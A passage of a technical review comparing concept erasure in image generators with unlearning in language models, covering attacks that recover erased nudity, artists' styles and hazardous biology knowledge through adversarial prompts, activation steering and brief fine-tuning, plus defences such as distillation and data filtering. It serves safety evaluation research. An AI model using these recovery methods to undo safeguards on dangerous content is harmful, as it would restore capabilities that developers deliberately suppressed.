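Most of these tests reach the model through its prompt, and a method that does well on them may do poorly on others. TINA+ uses no text. It starts from a picture of the concept, works back to a starting point from which the edited model might generate it with an empty prompt, and checks whether the concept reappears. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared TINA+ with six text-based attacks on Van Gogh's style. AdvUnlearn, in the table, adds adversarial prompts to training with ESD's objective.

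| Model | Ordinary prompts | Strongest text-based attack | TINA+ | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76% | 96% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

Training a model against hostile prompts evidently helps it resist those prompts, but not other kinds of attack. AdvUnlearn resisted five of the six text-based attacks almost completely, but under TINA+ its score was close to the unedited model's. This is probably because ESD's objective changes the prediction made with the concept's prompt but not the prediction made without a prompt.

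VisualErase trains both predictions. Xiang and colleagues take a picture in Van Gogh's style and use an image editor to make a realistic version of the same scene. They add noise ε to the latent of the first picture, *z*ˢʳᶜ, and work out what noise the model would have to predict for the sampler to arrive at the latent of the second, *z*ʳᵉᶠ:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

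Suppose one number in the latent is 1 in the Van Gogh and 0 in the realistic version. With α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and noise of 0.5, *z*ₜ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Predicting the true noise would lead back to the Van Gogh, so the model is trained to predict 1.1/0.6, or about 1.83, which leads to the realistic version. It learns this target with both the original prompt and an empty one, while a second loss term keeps its predictions on the realistic pictures steady.

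The result shows that robust erasure need not ruin a model, since the FID barely moved. The highest success rate of any attack was 8% for a celebrity's face and 0.1% for nudity. However, the group that built the defence also built TINA+, and the defence trains the same path that TINA+ tests. None of the seven attacks changes the weights, and everyday captions don't show what happened to styles close to Van Gogh's.

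Adversarial training can also fail because it has the wrong target. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing the word "nudity" with ESD changed the model's predictions substantially for "naked" but much less for "sexual" and "erotic". It replaced the hand-picked word with an embedding optimized to lie near the centre of the group of related words. This cut the rate at which UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from 76.05% to 26.06% for ESD and from 64.79% to 5.63% for AdvUnlearn.

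How much damage robust erasure must do to other concepts probably depends on the concept being erased. In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) identify the range of activations that an unwanted concept produces at a layer, let training change the layer's response inside that range, and bound the change just outside it. The bound is tight when wanted and unwanted activations lie far apart, but when their ranges nearly coincide, effective erasure has to allow some damage. Removing knowledge of dangerous biology raises a similar worry, because it shares much of its content with ordinary biology.

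### Putting back what the edit weakened

A test can also act directly on activations instead of using the prompt or the picture. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) introduced one such test, SAE-Audit, which checks whether a concept returns when researchers restore the internal signals that the edit weakened.

For cats, they write prompts in pairs that describe the same scene with a cat or with a dog. They run the original and the edited model on both and encode the activations with a sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model. For each feature *i*, μ_N is the average difference between cat and dog prompts in the original model and μ_E the same difference in the edited one. They score the features by

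$$A_i = \frac{|\mu_{N,i}|}{\text{Std}_i + \epsilon}, \qquad R_i = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{sign}(\mu_{N,i})\,\mu_{E,i}}{|\mu_{N,i}| + \epsilon},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad V_i = A_i(1 - R_i)$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a feature differs by 2.0 between cat and dog prompts in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so *A* is 4. If the difference in the edited model is only 0.2, *R* is 0.1 and the feature scores 3.6. If the difference is still 1.8, *R* is 0.9 and the feature scores 0.4. Features therefore score high if they were specific to cats and the edit switched them off.

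The audit takes the ten highest-scoring features at each of three blocks and adds their original differences to the edited model's activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma \odot (W_{\text{dec}}\,\pi)$$

The vector π holds μ_N for the chosen features and zero for the rest, σ undoes the SAE's input scaling, and α sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every prompt, position and denoising step, so this is ordinary steering with a carefully chosen direction. As a control, the researchers give the same values to 30 other features chosen at random.

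The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Each entry below gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the concept, first with the chosen features and then with the random ones. MACE is another method that edits cross-attention.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.00 |
| Nudity | 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.06 | 0.59 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.00 |
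| Seurat's style | 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.00 |
| Pikachu | 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 |
| Monet's style | 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Of 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 left enough successfully erased pictures to test. Shi and colleagues counted 40 of these as recovered, meaning the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. They were 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

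These figures are generous because each takes the better of two ways of choosing the blocks, which separately recovered 22 and 37 combinations, and because results on the test scenes influenced some of the design. Shi and colleagues therefore call the comparison exploratory. They then rebuilt the case of cats under UCE, fixed every setting and generated new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the intervention and in none with random features. The earlier figure was 0.76, but these prompts were harder, and even the original model produced a cat in only 21 pictures. Three human raters judged a separate sample and recognized a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the intervention and in 2 of 20 with the random control. A small trial on FLUX.1 was less convincing, with 11 successes in 48 pictures with the intervention, 8 with the random control and 6 from the edited model alone.

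The main difficulty with the audit is that the direction comes from the original model, so the cat may return partly because of information the researchers added. They tested this by adding a cat direction while prompting an edited model for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 without the intervention, and half the dogs disappeared. The direction can evidently produce a cat even when the prompt is for a dog.

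A single fixed vector doesn't specify where a cat's eyes and legs should go in a particular street scene. The edited model has to work that out, which suggests that it kept much of its ability to draw cats but lost the signal that triggers it. The failures only partly support this interpretation. Some pictures were filled with fur but had no cat, and others showed the shape of a Stormtrooper's helmet without its markings. A generator trained without any cats would be the natural control, but its activations would be arranged differently, so researchers couldn't simply reuse the vector in it.

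A failure to recover a concept proves even less. The researchers write that a null result is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". The main audit never recovered Monet's style, but a simpler direction, the average difference between activations with and without the style, recovered it in 88% of pictures under ESD-u. Changing the weights is a stronger test still. On five combinations of concept and erasure method, the researchers fine-tuned the edited model with the original as a guide and recovered the concept in 61% to 100% of pictures. These included Van Gogh under ESD-x and nudity under ESD-u, where the corresponding injection had recovered the concept in 0% and 8% of pictures.

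### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Research on language models relies more on fine-tuning to test whether a concept has been removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. At the middle level, its internal representation of the material is weaker. At the highest, true forgetting, even someone with full access to the weights can't recover the material. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level and calls the highest an open challenge.

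Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, supply the most direct evidence. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried eleven ways of getting it back. Five work through the prompt. The other six tamper with the model, either by changing its activations or by pruning or fine-tuning its weights. To rate the unlearning before any attack, they combined two things in one score:

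$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

*W* is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, *U* is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, *M* is the original model and *M′* is the edited one. A score of 1 means the edited model guesses at random on hazardous questions and has lost no general ability. ELM, the method that makes a model write less like an expert, lowered *W* from 0.70 to 0.24 and *U* from 0.6525 to 0.62. Its score is (0.46 − 0.0325)/0.45, or 0.95, the second highest of the eight.

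| Model | Biology questions | After the best prompt-based attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of long answers (MT-Bench, out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

ELM looks nearly perfect in the first column and fails completely in the third. RMU scored lower before the attacks but kept more of the knowledge inaccessible. Che and colleagues included TAR because it was designed to resist tampering. It did resist, but the model could barely hold a conversation afterwards.

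All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The examples were passages from biology papers, so these attacks too may have supplied some of the information being tested. But one step on 64 passages can hardly teach a model enough for a broad test of virology and genetics. More plausibly, the model still had the knowledge and the step removed whatever blocked it.

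Better evidence comes from fine-tuning on data unrelated to the target. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tries to make a model forget everything outside a chosen domain. After the model was trained further on 400 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, about 40% of attacks seeking harmful responses succeeded. The paper concludes that the harmful capabilities were suppressed and not fully erased. The Alpaca examples contain little that could have retaught those capabilities. However, the test measured harmful responses, and a model may become more willing to answer without becoming more knowledgeable.

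Newer methods still have this problem. *BLADE* (2026) reports a better balance of forgetting and retention than seven other methods on one part of a benchmark about fictitious authors. It also reports that its method performs worse after a single pass of training on the forgotten material.

Che and colleagues argue that tampering is relevant even to a company that keeps its weights secret, because fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve. On 64 of their 65 model versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. On 60 of the 65, it did at least as well as private attacks held by the UK AI Security Institute. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a stress test.

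### The same answers from different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that unlearning requires more than making a model answer exactly like one that never saw the material.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. As a control, they trained a third model from random weights to match the same outputs. Judged by behaviour alone, all three were now equally poor at Korean. But when each was trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. They found the same pattern when the skill to be removed was multiplication and division.

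This experiment is the clearest available demonstration that suppressing a concept differs from removing it. All the models received the same Korean text, so the text can't explain why one of them learned faster. The result also shows the limit of tests that look only at outputs, including image tests that only run a classifier on images generated from ordinary prompts.

It also suggests a remedy, which is to suppress the skill with an ordinary unlearning method and then train a fresh model on the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model learns the wanted behaviour without inheriting whatever stayed hidden in the old weights. Distilled models relearned the unwanted skill far more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

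Because training a fresh model is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partway:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The first term shrinks every weight θ and the second adds random noise *N*. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 1.0 and a noise value of 0.5 become 0.4 + 0.03, or 0.43. The developer then repairs the damaged model by training it on the suppressed model's outputs. Greater damage takes longer to repair but leaves less of the hidden skill. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation.

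The advantage was smaller on a realistic problem. When the target was hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, the repaired model relearned it more slowly but lost 4.88 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data. That is a reasonable guess, and a large developer could test it by repairing the model with more text.

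### Models that never learned the material

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer might prefer to keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, which amounted to 8.42% of the main training documents. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restore those it judged harmless.

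The filtered models scored low on hazardous biology, with no observed loss in other areas. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues say that safeguards added after training usually withstand only a few dozen steps, and report that filtering outperformed them by more than a factor of ten. The models could still use hazardous information placed in their context, which is a different threat from fine-tuning.

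Filtering seems to remove dangerous knowledge, or at least keep it out, but the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. There was therefore less to keep out than there would be in a stronger model. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who discovers a danger in a finished model.

The size of the advantage depends on the filter and the measure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares several filters with RMU on medical knowledge, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest models, undoing a filter that removes individual tokens took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing one that removes whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. That 1.5-fold gap is far from the one O'Brien and colleagues found, perhaps because one study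 measures how well a model predicts medical text and the other counts correct answers. Under every method, larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover the knowledge. This decline was steepest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grows with scale even though its own protection weakens.

*DETER* (2026) suppresses the unwanted subject throughout pretraining, rather than at the end of training, in models of up to 1 billion parameters. This made medical knowledge harder to acquire by fine-tuning than filtering alone did, with limited damage to other abilities.

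This result is useful, but it complicates the definition of removal. If a model learns a subject more slowly than one that never saw it, missing knowledge can't be the only reason, and something in the model must also obstruct learning. Fast relearning is therefore good evidence that the knowledge survived, but slow relearning could mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model is hard to train, or both.

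Filtering training data has worked less well in image generation, where it only about halved the number of nude pictures Stable Diffusion produced. An image filter has to catch every painting and beach scene, and a model can probably assemble a body from many partial views. A fair comparison with *Deep Ignorance* would need an image filter as aggressive as its text filter, which discarded a twelfth of the text.

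### Comparing pictures with quizzes

The two lines of research use different scales. One way to compare them is to ask what share of the lost performance a test restores:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{s_{\text{test}} - s_{\text{erased}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{erased}}}$$

For UCE under textual inversion, this gives (71.2 − 4.4)/(78.0 − 4.4), or 91%. The table compares UCE with ELM because both are well-known methods that do little harm to other abilities. The image-model figure for fine-tuning covers only cats.

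| Help given to the edited model | UCE, images | ELM, text |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized wording | 30% | 30% |
| An unfinished output from the original model | 78% | Not among Che and colleagues' tests |
| A learned embedding or changed activations | 91% with a learned word | Tested, but with less effect than fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning of the weights | 61% | 102% |

The figures in the first row are equal only because of which tests the researchers chose, but the broader agreement between the two kinds of model is probably not a coincidence. In both, when a method passes ordinary tests, clever wording still recovers part of the concept, and stronger intervention recovers most or all of it. Research on language models has its clearest gap on unfinished output and is further along on activations. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) looks for suppressed knowledge in the activations of language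 models after unlearning, as SAE-Audit does for image models, and also tests whether steering brings it back.

In both fields, methods that suppress a concept robustly often reduce the model's general ability. Models treated with STEREO or gradient ascent lose unrelated concepts, and those treated with TAR lose fluent conversation. VisualErase, distillation and filtering are exceptions, but VisualErase needs carefully edited pairs of pictures, distillation needs a large amount of computation, and filtering needs a new model. A comparison limited to quick edits of finished models would therefore overstate how much general ability a well-funded developer must give up for robustness.

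The comparison is weakest where it depends on what a score means. A classifier scores how much a picture looks like a cat or a Van Gogh, and surface features can inflate that score. In Shi and colleagues' audit, nearly uniform orange fields scored between 0.84 and 0.93 as Van Goghs, below the strict threshold of 0.951. On a multiple-choice quiz, a model can choose the right option by elimination or from the way the options read, and may still be unable to explain a procedure. O'Brien and colleagues tried to limit such shortcuts with a more robust subset of the questions and a version without answer options.

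The scores also differ in what counts as failure. A service that promises no explicit pictures fails if one in twenty is explicit, and each such picture is itself a harm. A few more correct answers on a virology quiz harm nobody, and even full recovery on the quiz is far from enough to build a weapon. So a recovered share of 30% can be disastrous for pictures and tolerable for a quiz, or the reverse if the few recovered answers are the ones that matter.

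Measuring relearning speed avoids some of this, since it compares two models on the same task and doesn't need tasks to match across fields. The experiment with English and Korean could be adapted to pictures. Researchers could train one small image generator on pictures without churches and another on pictures that include them, erase churches from the second, and count how many pictures of churches each needs before it can draw one. If the erased model learned no faster than the model that never saw churches, that would be better evidence of removal than any of the image tests above.

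## Sparse autoencoders on the text embeddings that condition an image

Erasure usually means changing a model's weights, but some researchers instead change the representation of the prompt that reaches the generator. They train an SAE on the text encoder's activations, then use its features to adjust those activations before they reach the denoising network. The main obstacle to bringing this technique back to language models, where SAEs originated, is the encoder's position upstream of the generator. The encoder itself is less of an obstacle because it is a kind of language model.

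### One way in

In Stable Diffusion, a prompt can affect the picture only through the conditioning embedding. If *E* is the text encoder, then

$$p(\text{image} \mid \text{prompt}) = p(\text{image} \mid E(\text{prompt}))$$

If an edit gives two prompts the same embedding, the model must produce the same distribution of pictures for both. For example, if the edit turns the embedding of "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh" into that of "a harbour", the denoising network receives the same embedding whichever prompt the user typed. Since the text encoder runs only once, a single edit lasts for the whole generation.

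The equation doesn't guarantee that the concept stays out of the picture. The denoising network can still produce Van Gogh's style, and recovery methods that use no text, such as TINA+, bypass the encoder. Some concepts also appear when the prompt doesn't mention them. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that I2P, a set of 4,703 user prompts, leads Stable Diffusion to produce explicit images although the prompts contain no inappropriate words. For a concept like nudity, the edit may have to push the embedding away from the concept as well as delete any mention of it.

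Tian and colleagues also give practical reasons for working on the encoder. The denoising network is complicated and often runs for about 50 steps, so even small changes inside it can have unexpected effects. Methods that edit it mostly change the cross-attention matrices that process the text embedding, which suggests that changing the embedding itself would be enough. Kim and Ghadiyaram add that users can name the concept in words, and that many image generators use the same few text encoders. One SAE could therefore work for several generators.

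### A steering vector that passes through an SAE

In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained an SAE on the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To steer, they run a second prompt through the encoder. This concept prompt describes what they want to add or remove, and for nudity it is a list of words such as "naked" and "topless". If *x* is the activation for the user's prompt and *x*_C the activation for the concept prompt, the edit is

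$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\bigl(\lambda\,\text{ENC}(x_C)\bigr)$$

A negative λ removes the concept. Because the decoder's matrix is linear, the added term equals λ times a quantity that depends only on the concept prompt. A request for a harbour at dusk therefore gets exactly the same shift as a request for a nude, whereas a true feature filter would leave the harbour request unchanged. The method is a steering vector passed through an SAE, or more precisely one such vector for each token position.

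The SAE's contribution follows from its reconstruction formula. If *r* is the part of *x*_C that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ENC}(x_C) = x_C - b_{\text{pre}} - r$$

so the SAE strips a constant offset and a residue from the concept prompt's activation. It doesn't limit the result to a few features either, because Kim and Ghadiyaram switch off the TopK step when they steer. They also tried adding *x*_C alone, *x*_C without the offset, and *x*_C without the residue. These versions left some unsafe content or damaged the pictures, which suggests that the SAE helps, but the evidence is a set of example images without success rates. A numerical comparison with an ordinary steering vector, such as the average difference between prompts with and without nudity, would be more informative.

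The table shows how often a detector found nudity in images generated from I2P prompts and, on average, from four sets of adversarial prompts. The last two columns evaluate images generated from ordinary captions. TraSCE also does not change the model's weights, but it steers during denoising, while MACE edits the weights.

| Method | I2P | Four adversarial sets | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
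| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.8% | 87.05% | 31.3 | 16.71 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.28% | 30.8 | 18.67 |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.75% | 29.9 | 17.41 |
| MACE | 1.51% | 1.68% | 28.7 | 16.80 |

The method was the best of those that don't change the model's weights, and it added only 0.14 seconds to a three-second generation. MACE was more robust on the adversarial sets, but its images matched ordinary captions less well. The constant shift seems to do little harm to safe images. When 22 volunteers compared 50 safe images with their steered versions, they preferred the original about 45% of the time and the steered version about as often.

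The I2P result makes the method look better than it should, because the SAE was trained on the I2P prompts and the layer, dictionary size and strength in the table are the ones that scored lowest on I2P. Changing the strength from λ = −0.1 to λ = −0.5 cut the rate from 2.59% to 0.36%. The adversarial sets are a fairer test because the SAE wasn't trained on them, but Kim and Ghadiyaram used a stronger setting there, λ = −0.7. A public service can't know in advance which prompts are attacks, so it would have to choose one strength for all prompts or find a way to tell them apart.

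Violence was much harder to remove than nudity. On 750 adversarial prompts, 43.73% of the steered images still contained violence. This may be because the concept prompt, "violence, blood", covers only part of what the detector classifies as violent.

### Sparing the features that other concepts need

Tian and colleagues do make the edit depend on the user's prompt. Their method, Interpret-then-Deactivate, first lists the features that respond most strongly to the target concept, taking each feature's highest activation over the concept's tokens. It then removes from the list every feature that also responds strongly to a concept the developer wants to keep:

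$$\hat{F}_{\text{target}} = F_{\text{target}} \setminus \bigcup_{C \in \text{retained}} F_C$$

Suppose the four strongest features for each of these prompts are as follows.

| Prompt | Strongest features |
|---|---|
| "Van Gogh" (target) | painting, thick brushwork, swirling sky, Van Gogh |
| "Monet" (retained) | painting, thick brushwork, water lilies, Monet |
| "a harbour at dusk" (retained) | harbour, boats, dusk, water |

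Subtracting the retained concepts' features leaves "swirling sky" and "Van Gogh". If the developer also retains "Munch", and "swirling sky" is among Munch's features, only "Van Gogh" remains. The edit can damage concepts missing from a short list of retained concepts, but a long list can leave no features to edit. To erase celebrities, Tian and colleagues retained 100 other celebrities and 1,000 ordinary captions. To erase several concepts at once, they combine the targets' feature lists, which requires no further training.

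The method then multiplies the selected activations by a factor, in practice a negative one. With a factor of −2, an activation of 3 becomes −6, so the edit reverses the feature instead of switching it off. A factor of −2 was enough for celebrities and artists' styles, but nudity needed −4. This fits the idea that a concept that appears without being requested has to be pushed in the opposite direction.

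To avoid adding the SAE's reconstruction error to ordinary prompts, the method compares each embedding *e* with its edited reconstruction *ê* and uses *ê* only if the prompt seems to contain a target. In the example, changing the "Van Gogh" activation from 3 to −6 moves the embedding 9 units along that feature's direction, so the squared distance between *e* and *ê* is about 81. For a harbour prompt in which no selected feature is active, the squared distance comes only from the SAE's usual error and might be 0.25. A threshold of 10 would separate the two. The published rule doesn't specify which side of the threshold indicates a target, but it is probably the larger distance, because the gate became more accurate as the factor became more negative.

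Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once. A detector that had recognized more than 99% of the original pictures of them recognized none afterwards. It still recognized 100 other celebrities in 89.12% of their pictures, the same rate as for the unedited model. The conditions were favourable because the SAE's training data included the names of both groups. On 10,000 user prompts that weren't in the training data, the FID between the edited and unedited models' pictures was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for CPE, the next best method, which trains a separate module for each concept. In one set of experiments, the gate wrongly flagged up to 4% of these prompts.

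On I2P, the number of exposed body parts the detector found fell from 743 to 18, compared with 40 for CPE. Ten of the 18 were male genitals, up from seven with the unedited model.

Results under attack are harder to compare. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against Interpret-then-Deactivate 12.61% of the time. Tian and colleagues report a 66.90% success rate against MACE, but Kim and Ghadiyaram report 2.82% for the same method under an attack of the same name. This is probably because Kim and Ghadiyaram used a fixed list of 142 prompts, while Tian and colleagues ran the attack tool, which can search for new prompts against each model. If so, the average of 4.28% for Concept Steerers reflects how it handles known attacks, and an attacker who adapts to it could succeed far more often.

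This kind of subtraction suits names because a name can have its own feature, while dangerous biology may not. If a developer retained ordinary virology, the subtraction might remove most of the features that make a request dangerous.

### Which layer and which token

A text encoder passes meaning between tokens, so an edit at one layer and token may miss meaning that has already moved to other tokens. Tian and colleagues could erase concepts at any layer, but when they targeted nudity, edits at some early layers left exposed chests in the pictures. Edits to celebrities' names in the later half of the encoder kept more of the scene. For example, a picture could remain an oil painting of a person, but the person was no longer recognizable. When Kim and Ghadiyaram tried to remove violence, about 44% of pictures were still violent after edits at the tenth or twelfth layer, compared with more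 than 80% after edits at the eighth or earlier.

*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) works on the text encoder's final output, because the image generator receives that output. The researchers trained an SAE on about 800 million token embeddings from T5, an encoder that both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use. To find a direction for laughing, they compare prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". For each prompt, they take every feature's highest activation over the tokens, then divide the second prompt's values by the first's. They keep features with high ratios, such as one that rises from 0.1 to 4 (a ratio of 40), and drop those that barely change, such as one that stays at 5 (a ratio of 1). They repeat this for 100 pairs of prompts and extract the direction the pairs have in common.

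The edit then changes a single token. Adding the direction to "woman" makes the woman laugh without changing the child beside her. The same directions worked on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 without further training, which is good evidence that one SAE can work with two generators, although the evidence for Stable Diffusion 3.5 consists of example pictures. The failed edits show that the diffusion model does more than render the edited text, although Kamenetsky and colleagues describe it as "merely" a renderer. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green turned it into something like a cartoon.

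The method also makes the edit weak in the early generation steps, which settle the layout, and stronger in the later ones, which add detail. The conditioning embedding normally stays fixed, but a developer can use a different version at each step.

Changing one token works well for adding an attribute, but removing a concept is harder because every token that carries it has to be edited. Information from the words "Van Gogh" can spread to later tokens at each layer of the encoder, so by the last layer, editing only those two words may leave the concept in the rest of the prompt.

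The end-of-sentence token is an obvious place for such information to collect, because CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right and this token can draw on the whole prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained their SAE on that token alone, using 257,478 short biographies. For each profession, they took the average difference between the features for men and for women. They then used this difference to correct the token that names the profession, to avoid disturbing the rest of the prompt.

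The correction had a small effect. In ten pictures for each of 83 professions, the more common gender accounted for 85.18% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew before the correction and 83.49% after it, a difference of about 14 pictures out of 830. Perfect balance would be 50%. One reason for the small effect may be that the published formula always subtracts the male-minus-female direction. As written, it would shift pictures of nurses, whom the model presumably already draws mostly as women, further toward women.

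Computing the direction from the prompt's end-of-sentence token gave slightly worse results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, by two pictures, and clearly worse results on version 1.5, where the figure rose from 81.93% to 86.14%. The end-of-sentence token summarizes the prompt, but it is evidently not always the best source of information about one detail in it.

Having several text encoders can make a model harder to steer. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered the original Stable Diffusion towards attributes such as "elderly" and "anime", but found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer, which they attribute to its three text encoders. They trained one SAE on the combined output of all three, and many of its features had no clear meaning. Kamenetsky and colleagues had more success on the same model with an SAE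 for only one of the encoders, T5. Steering one encoder may be enough to add a smile, but when the goal is to erase a concept, the other two could still pass it on.

### Meaning stored in padding

Image generators usually extend each prompt to a fixed length with padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own. Language models mask these tokens so that they have no effect, but many image generators process them like any others. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) tested whether padding affects the image. They encoded the prompt and, separately, a sequence of only padding, which gave them "clean" padding with no information from the prompt. They then replaced either the prompt's own tokens or its padding with clean padding, and compared the resulting images with those from the full embedding. They measured similarity with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a relative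 of the FID that suits smaller samples. Lower values mean more similar images.

| Model | Text encoder | KID with only the prompt's own tokens | KID with only its padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM, an early latent diffusion model | Trained for image generation | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Language model fine-tuned for image generation | 7.37 | 0.48 |

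The padding carried almost no information when developers froze the text encoder and trained only the generator, but when they trained both, the encoder learned to store meaning there. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding reproduced the original image better than the prompt's words did, and most of the padding's information was in the part nearest the prompt. An SAE edit that skips the padding could therefore work well on one model and fail on another.

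In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the text representation changes as the picture develops, so editing the encoder's output sets only the representation's starting point. Toker and colleagues replaced the empty padding throughout denoising and found that these models had used it as scratch space for information about the picture.

In *AsemConsist*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) compared the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Only the padding from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, kept much of the prompt's meaning. T5's padding mostly pointed in one direction whatever the prompt. Writing extra meaning into the padding made the pictures match the text better only when the padding was OpenCLIP's. This is consistent with the finding that padding from a frozen encoder is dispensable. Replacing the padding tests whether the picture needs it, and the picture may not need it if the words contain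 the same information. The redundant copy still matters for erasure, because once a concept has been removed from the words, the padding may be the generator's only source of it.

### The same edit in a language model

In a language model, the same layers process the prompt and generate the answer. Suppose a developer removes the concept "Van Gogh" at the prompt's token positions in layer 20 of a 32-layer model. In the layers before that, the answer's tokens can still attend to the unedited prompt, so the concept still reaches the answer.

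Editing every position at layer 20 closes that route, because everything the higher layers receive passes through the residual stream there. In this sense, a language model does have a bottleneck. But the conditioning embedding contains only the prompt, so an imprecise edit to it leaves the denoising network itself intact. The residual stream also contains intermediate work on the answer, including its grammar and any plans for later text, which an edit can damage.

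A language model can also reintroduce a suppressed concept because it reads its own output. If the edit fails once and the model writes "the painter of *The Starry Night*", the model has a clue at every later token that wasn't in the prompt. The edit then has to suppress the concept again at each new position, perhaps through different features.

A gate like the one in Interpret-then-Deactivate would also have a harder task in a language model, because it would have to check every token instead of checking a short prompt once. If each token had an independent 1% chance of wrongly triggering the gate, a 500-token answer would have five unnecessary edits on average and a 99% chance of at least one.

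Reusing one SAE across image generators has no close counterpart in language models. Two language models from different developers have different residual streams, so each needs its own SAE, although models fine-tuned from the same base model might be able to share one.

Some image generators also lack a separate interface, and they help to show what depends on having one. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied Z-Image, a diffusion model that puts text and image tokens in one sequence and processes both with the same weights. Fine-tuning those weights to erase a concept, using ESD or a method designed for FLUX, turned the images into noise. Blocking attention to the concept's token removed the concept, but a misspelling such as "Eiffle" for "Eiffel" brought it back.

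Their solution restores the boundary artificially. If *H* contains the activations of all the tokens and *W* is one of the shared matrices, the edited layer computes

$$H' = HW + S_T H\,\Delta W$$

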